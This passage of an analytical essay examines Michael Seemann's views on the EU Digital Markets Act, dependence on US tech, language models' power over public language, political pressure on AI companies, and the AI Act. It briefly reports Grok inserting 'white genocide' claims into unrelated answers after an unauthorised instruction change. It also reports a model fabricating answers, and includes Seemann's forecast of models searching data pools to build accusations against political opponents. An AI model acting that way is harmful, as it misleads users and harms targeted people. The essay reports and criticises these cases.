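| Separate search from other businesses | Gatekeepers may not rank their own services above rivals' | The company stays whole and the Commission polices its ranking |
| Outside services on platform data | Users can send their own data to another service continuously, and rival search engines can buy search data | No right to friends' posts, so no outside news feed |
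| Freedom to rebuild interfaces | Outside products get access to phone functions, and large messengers must connect with rivals that ask | The gatekeeper has to cooperate, whereas he wanted outsiders to need no permission |

The Commission preliminarily found in March 2025 that Google was still favouring its own services in search, eight years after first fining it for this. That supports Seemann's case for removing the motive. The DMA allows break-ups only after systematic violations, but the Commission has come closer to his remedy under ordinary competition law. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion over online advertising, where Google serves both buyers and sellers and runs the exchange between them. Its preliminary view was that only selling part of the business would resolve the conflict of interest.

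Apple's case shows how much work a duty to cooperate creates. Lasota and Palepu (2024), in *Recap on vertical interoperability under the DMA*, described the difficulties free-software projects had when they asked Apple for access. On 19 March 2025 the Commission issued two decisions specifying what Apple must do, one to improve the procedure for such requests and the other to make it easier to connect other companies' devices (PONT Data&Privacy, *One Size Connects All*, 2025). In May 2026 the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano (2026) still gave the example of Samsung earbuds, which may lack features on an iPhone that Apple's own earbuds have. Apple has also held back some new features in the EU and blamed the DMA. Seemann predicted this kind of drawback, although Apple has an obvious interest in making the law look burdensome.

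The DMA's rules for messengers first cover basic messages and files between two people, and later groups and calls. In November 2025 Meta announced WhatsApp's first outside connections in Europe, with two little-known services, BirdyChat and Haiket. Signal's users still could not write to WhatsApp contacts in May 2026, as Real Instituto Elcano noted, partly because Signal feared for its users' privacy and did not want to connect. Requiring the dominant service to open up therefore achieves little if the rivals people actually use do not connect to it.

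The rules on data have not produced a market for news feeds either. The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling, but they supply that feed themselves. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to stop resetting the choice of users who had selected such a feed.

### His later comments on European dependence

Seemann now describes dependence on American technology in much harsher terms. In March 2025, in issue 48 of his newsletter *Krasse Links*, he attacked plans to introduce software from Palantir, the American data-analysis company that Peter Thiel co-founded, in police forces across Germany. He accused the incoming coalition of selling off democracy to "tech oligarchs" while spending heavily on tanks. He also wrote that Silicon Valley's only real innovation was to discover network effects in the mid-2000s, and that its platforms have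 lived on "lock-in rents" ever since. Lock-in rents are the profits a company makes because its users cannot easily leave, and easier connections to outside services would reduce them.

In *Krasse Links No 75* (December 2025), Seemann recommended *The Authoritarian Stack*, a project in which Francesca Bria and her team map the ties between technology companies, investors and politicians. The project's call to build alternatives resembles one he made in 2016.

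Seemann's Public Stack would need governments to keep investing in open source for at least ten years, and he evidently doubts that they have the resolve. In his newsletter in April 2026, he predicted that once Trump was gone, Europeans would be relieved, say that the adults were back and sign every contract put in front of them. Dependence is also the subject of the 2026 podcast episode *Warum wir abhängiger sind als wir denken* ("Why we are more dependent than we think"), which he said became rather apocalyptic towards the end.

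## What has he said about AI companies and the AI Act?

In 2016 Seemann saw AI mainly as a competition for data. When the Bundestag committee asked how machine learning and connected devices would change platforms, he replied that skilled IT staff would gradually matter less and training data more. He expected those with plenty of data to have more efficient processes, better decisions and safer infrastructure, and said the large platforms were already ahead. He therefore wanted the state to collect data and do its own AI research. He proposed this as part of a plan to secure public IT without depending on Apple, Google or Microsoft, not as a general industrial policy for AI.

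He did not specify which data the state should collect or how the law would limit their use. In the same statement, he said outdated laws, including data protection, copyright and some liability rules, were smothering digital innovation in Germany. By 2025 he was writing about what a government can do to people once it has their data in one place.

### Who controls what the models write?

Seemann's 2023 paper *Die Graphnahme der Sprache* starts from speech act theory, which holds that saying something can also do something, as a promise does. He argued that people fight over cultural dominance largely through everyday usage, by introducing ways of speaking and repeating them. Language models automate such acts, so he expected them to disrupt every aspect of that dominance. *Graphnahme*, roughly "capture of the graph", is his word for how companies gain control over the settings in which people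 interact.

In issue 51 of *Krasse Links* (about the end of April 2025), Seemann argued that the better a company controls its language model's output, the more influence it gains over a society's shared meanings. He calls the models "mass speech-act weapons" (translated from German). When people write, he explained, they choose each word by guessing what their readers will expect. Training on masses of text gives a model a compressed imprint of these expectations, which it uses like a map to find plausible ways to continue a text. Once very large numbers of people use the model, the phrasings and framings it favours can come to seem normal.

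Some evidence suggests that language models affect how people speak and think. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura et al., 2024) found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", became more common in academic talks on YouTube after its release. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), about 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an AI assistant that favoured one side. The people who used the assistant leaned towards that side in their texts and in a survey afterwards. Seemann's argument about power depends on a company being able to shift a whole society's language on purpose, which neither study shows.

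Seemann also worries that language models make human knowledge more uniform. In December 2025 he recommended an essay on this by the AI researcher Deepak Varuvel Dennison, who describes how much of that knowledge belongs to particular places. The effect doesn't require anyone to intend it, so it would remain even if every AI company were honest.

### Political pressure on AI companies

Seemann's main example of control in 2025 was the US House Judiciary Committee's subpoenas to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and ten other companies. The Associated Press had reported that the subpoenas concerned the companies' past efforts to reduce bias in AI. Republicans called the results of those efforts "woke AI".

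Seemann conceded part of their case. He wrote that correcting a measured inequality through deliberate unequal treatment is literally a diversity measure, and that companies can do it badly. Google's image generator had answered a request for America's founding fathers with images of men who appeared to be Black, Asian and Native American. He still thought such corrections were important because the biases are real and make products worse. He saw the subpoenas as Trump's first step towards the *Gleichschaltung* of the models, using the Nazi term for forcing institutions into line.

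In July 2025, Trump also ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order uses the state's purchasing power, which Seemann had recommended using to spread open source. Seemann's objection to neutral news feeds applies here too. A model's answers always reflect somebody's values, so an official who certifies a model as neutral is choosing which values it should reflect.

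He also predicted that Elon Musk, who was struggling to rid his chatbot Grok of "wokeness", would eventually succeed. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers on unrelated subjects, and Musk's company xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. It is evidently easy to steer a chatbot crudely but harder to steer one without people noticing.

Seemann's account of training suggests one reason. OpenAI's model o3 had made things up on 33% of the questions in a test about people, about twice the rate of its predecessor, o1. He guessed that everything a model has learned is connected, so adjusting parts of it to improve benchmark scores slightly distorts the rest. If he is right, political tuning should also make a model less accurate. He did ask whether the companies would ruin their own products to suit the times.

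### Government data and Palantir

The same issue deals with the pooling of government data. In *The Atlantic*, Ian Bogost and Charlie Warzel had described how Musk's Department of Government Efficiency gained access to records across the federal government and began to combine them. Seemann forecast what would follow:

1. A language model works through a list of political opponents and searches the pool for anything usable against them.
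2. It drafts the paperwork, such as a criminal complaint, a warning letter or a request for deportation.
3. The authorities use these documents to terrorise the people on the list.

He borrowed the name "Brandolini's lawfare" for this, after the rule that refuting nonsense takes far more effort than producing it. The accusations need not be true, because just answering them takes time and money. This was a forecast and he had no case to show, but his point about time and money is convincing. Independent courts could still throw out bad accusations, but the accused would first have to find a lawyer.

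The forecast is in tension with his earlier wish for the state to gather data. In 2016 he was thinking of attacks on computers, not files on citizens. But a later government can use the data for purposes that those who gathered it never intended, and open-source software does not prevent that.

He fears Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers of such systems. In *Krasse Links No 83* (April 2026), Seemann discussed a manifesto that Palantir had posted on X, which calls for hard power built on software and predicts an age of deterrence built on AI. He read it as "tech-fascist" and expected it to become the dominant agenda after Trump. A podcast he appeared on that month treated language as a form of infrastructure. On that view, an authority that drafts its letters with one company's model depends on that company for its wording as well as its software.

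### Do AI companies have network power?

In issue 83, Seemann doubted that AI companies have anything comparable to the network effects that made platforms strong. He recalled a leaked 2023 memo in which a Google employee warned that the company had no "moat", or lasting protection against competitors. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue so easily that he considered the models largely interchangeable. He thought AI might become a low-margin business like internet access, even if it took over much of the world's work. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) supports his view, putting the best freely downloadable models about three months behind the best closed ones.

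People who change chatbots lose little more than some saved history, whereas people who leave WhatsApp lose touch with friends. If switching chatbots is that easy, no single owner can control public language for long, which limits his argument about language. The danger is greater where a model is part of a platform that people cannot easily leave, as Grok is on X, or where a government pressures all the big providers at once.

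Emotional attachment could also tie people to one chatbot, even without a network of other users. In March 2025 Seemann discussed a study, partly by OpenAI, in which the heaviest users were more likely to regard ChatGPT as a friend. He thought that if anything saved the AI industry, it would probably be exploiting emotional dependence.

Seemann drew a much more drastic conclusion from thin margins, namely that the "AI coup" was not optional. He wrote that meeting popular needs would not repay the investment, so the companies would have to help those in power secure their power, and governments would rescue them in a crash only in return for that help. This reasoning is hasty, because internet providers live with low margins without staging coups, and investors can simply lose their money.

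The sums involved are a better reason for concern. Seemann quoted an estimate by the economists Ricardo Hausmann and Andrés Velasco that, to justify their share prices, the leading AI firms would within a decade need roughly $2.4 trillion a year in additional revenue from abroad. He compared that to about 14 Marshall Plans every year, with Europe among those paying.

### The data-centre secrecy clause

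Seemann did criticise one EU rule on AI infrastructure. Investigate Europe and Tech Policy Press had found that the European Commission adopted a secrecy clause drafted by Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope in a 2024 regulation on energy efficiency. Operators report the energy and water use of their data centres to the Commission, but the public sees only national totals.

Seemann explained the effect with a formula for the value of a bet:

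value = p × U(success) + (1 − p) × U(failure)

Here p is the chance of success and U is what each outcome is worth. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 50. Its expected value is 9 − 5 = 4. If nobody counts the loss, it appears to be 9. Seemann said that secrecy lets people round up p. Strictly, secrecy hides U(failure), but either mistake makes the project look better than it is.

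### Can a model go beyond human expectations?

Seemann's judgements about what AI can do have proved less accurate than those about who controls it. In March 2025 he declared that there would be no AI agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks for their users. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, 2026) described agents that browse the web, send email and make purchases.

Seemann wrote in issue 51 that language models can find new, plausible and sometimes useful paths, but never paths beyond our expectations. A result on 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, is a good test of this. The task is to decide whether yes-or-no values for n variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Most researchers expected any method to need about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero, and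 many other results relied on this assumption.

AI refuted this assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in October 2026. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, described OpenAI's result, which came with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic (2026) published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. The notation o(n) means the exponent grows more slowly than n, so no fixed c works. Seemann's sentence is therefore false as a claim about what experts expect.

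If he replied that the proof still follows mathematical rules that people laid down, every correct proof would count as expected, and no result could contradict him. He gives better advice in the same issue, which is to understand a machine-learning system through the environment in which it learned, as AlphaGo learned to win in the environment of Go. Developers also train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, and this training rewards a surprising solution as much as a familiar one.

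The sentence may not reflect his present view. In *Krasse Links No 94* (November 2026), Seemann returned to the subject, opening with a joke about the Turing machine and the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that AI had helped to prove that month.

His argument about power does not depend on the claim. A company gains influence over language if many people use its model and the company can steer the answers, whether or not the model can discover anything. More capable models could strengthen the argument, because people would consult them on more questions and find their mistakes harder to spot.

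### What EU law requires of AI companies

No comment by Seemann on the AI Act has come to light, so applying his concerns to it is an inference. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks, have applied since August 2025. Providers must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give companies that build on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
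- publish a summary of the training content

Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

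Germany missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming its authorities under the AI Act because its governing coalition had collapsed, according to Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*.

The changes of 2026 began with a Commission package to simplify digital law. AK Europa's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), a position paper from the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was reopening laws that did not yet fully apply. In May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help select job applicants or support the police. These duties now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The agreement also includes a ban on sexualised deepfakes, which netzpolitik.org's *KI und Datenschutz* had reported might still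 be added. The core duties for general-purpose models stayed in place.

The DSA covers an AI service mainly when it is part of a platform or counts as a search engine. Whether ChatGPT qualified was an open question. Grok was a clearer case because it runs inside X. When users flooded X with sexualised images of women in January 2026, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot, and netzpolitik.org's *Digitale Gewalt* reported that the EU might use an urgent procedure. The Commission opened formal proceedings later that month.

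The DMA has no category for chatbots or language models, but it lists virtual assistants and cloud computing. It also applies when a gatekeeper uses an established service to favour its own AI. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings on how Google must give rival AI services access to the Android functions that Gemini uses. The proceedings also cover whether chatbot providers may obtain Google's search data.

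### Which of his concerns do these rules address?

| His concern | What EU rules do | What they leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large companies hold the training data | Require a public summary of training content | Smaller developers do not get the data |
| Companies steer what models write | Require risk checks for the most powerful models and the largest platforms | Providers need not publish the instructions that shape answers |
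| A government leans on AI companies | Apply to every model sold in the EU | They cannot stop pressure from a provider's home government |
| A state compiles files on its opponents | Restrict data use and ban predicting crimes from a profile alone | Duties for police systems start late, and national security is exempt |
| Data centres hide their costs | Require reports on energy and water | The public gets no figures for individual sites |

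The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is the part of the rules closest to his argument about language. Signatories agree to assess "harmful manipulation", which includes the strategic distortion of what large populations believe. It would be hard to prove that a slow shift in vocabulary fits that definition, and the company makes the first assessment itself.

A separate part of the Commission's proposed package would loosen data protection rules for AI training. The Bundesrat, the chamber of Germany's state governments, strongly criticized the planned exceptions for especially sensitive data. Looser rules could help smaller European developers, as Seemann might have hoped in 2016, but the companies that already hold the most personal data would probably gain more.

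Copyright has also become a harder question for him. In 2016 he wanted to weaken it where it protects a manufacturer's technical locks. In 2025 he called the imitation of Studio Ghibli's films by OpenAI's image generator a violation of boundaries, and he endorsed the blogger tante's description of it as a display of power over artists. The two positions are compatible, because breaking a lock lets competitors into the market, while imitation on that scale lets a large company profit from other people's work. But the AI Act would do little for the studio, because copyright generally protects particular works and not a style.

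None of these duties gives Europe its own models or data centres. A German expert commission's recommendations are closer to the measures Seemann proposed in 2016. The *Abschlussbericht* of the Kommission Wettbewerb und Künstliche Intelligenz calls for open interfaces, smarter public purchasing and support for open source to reduce dependence. It also calls for firm enforcement of the DMA.
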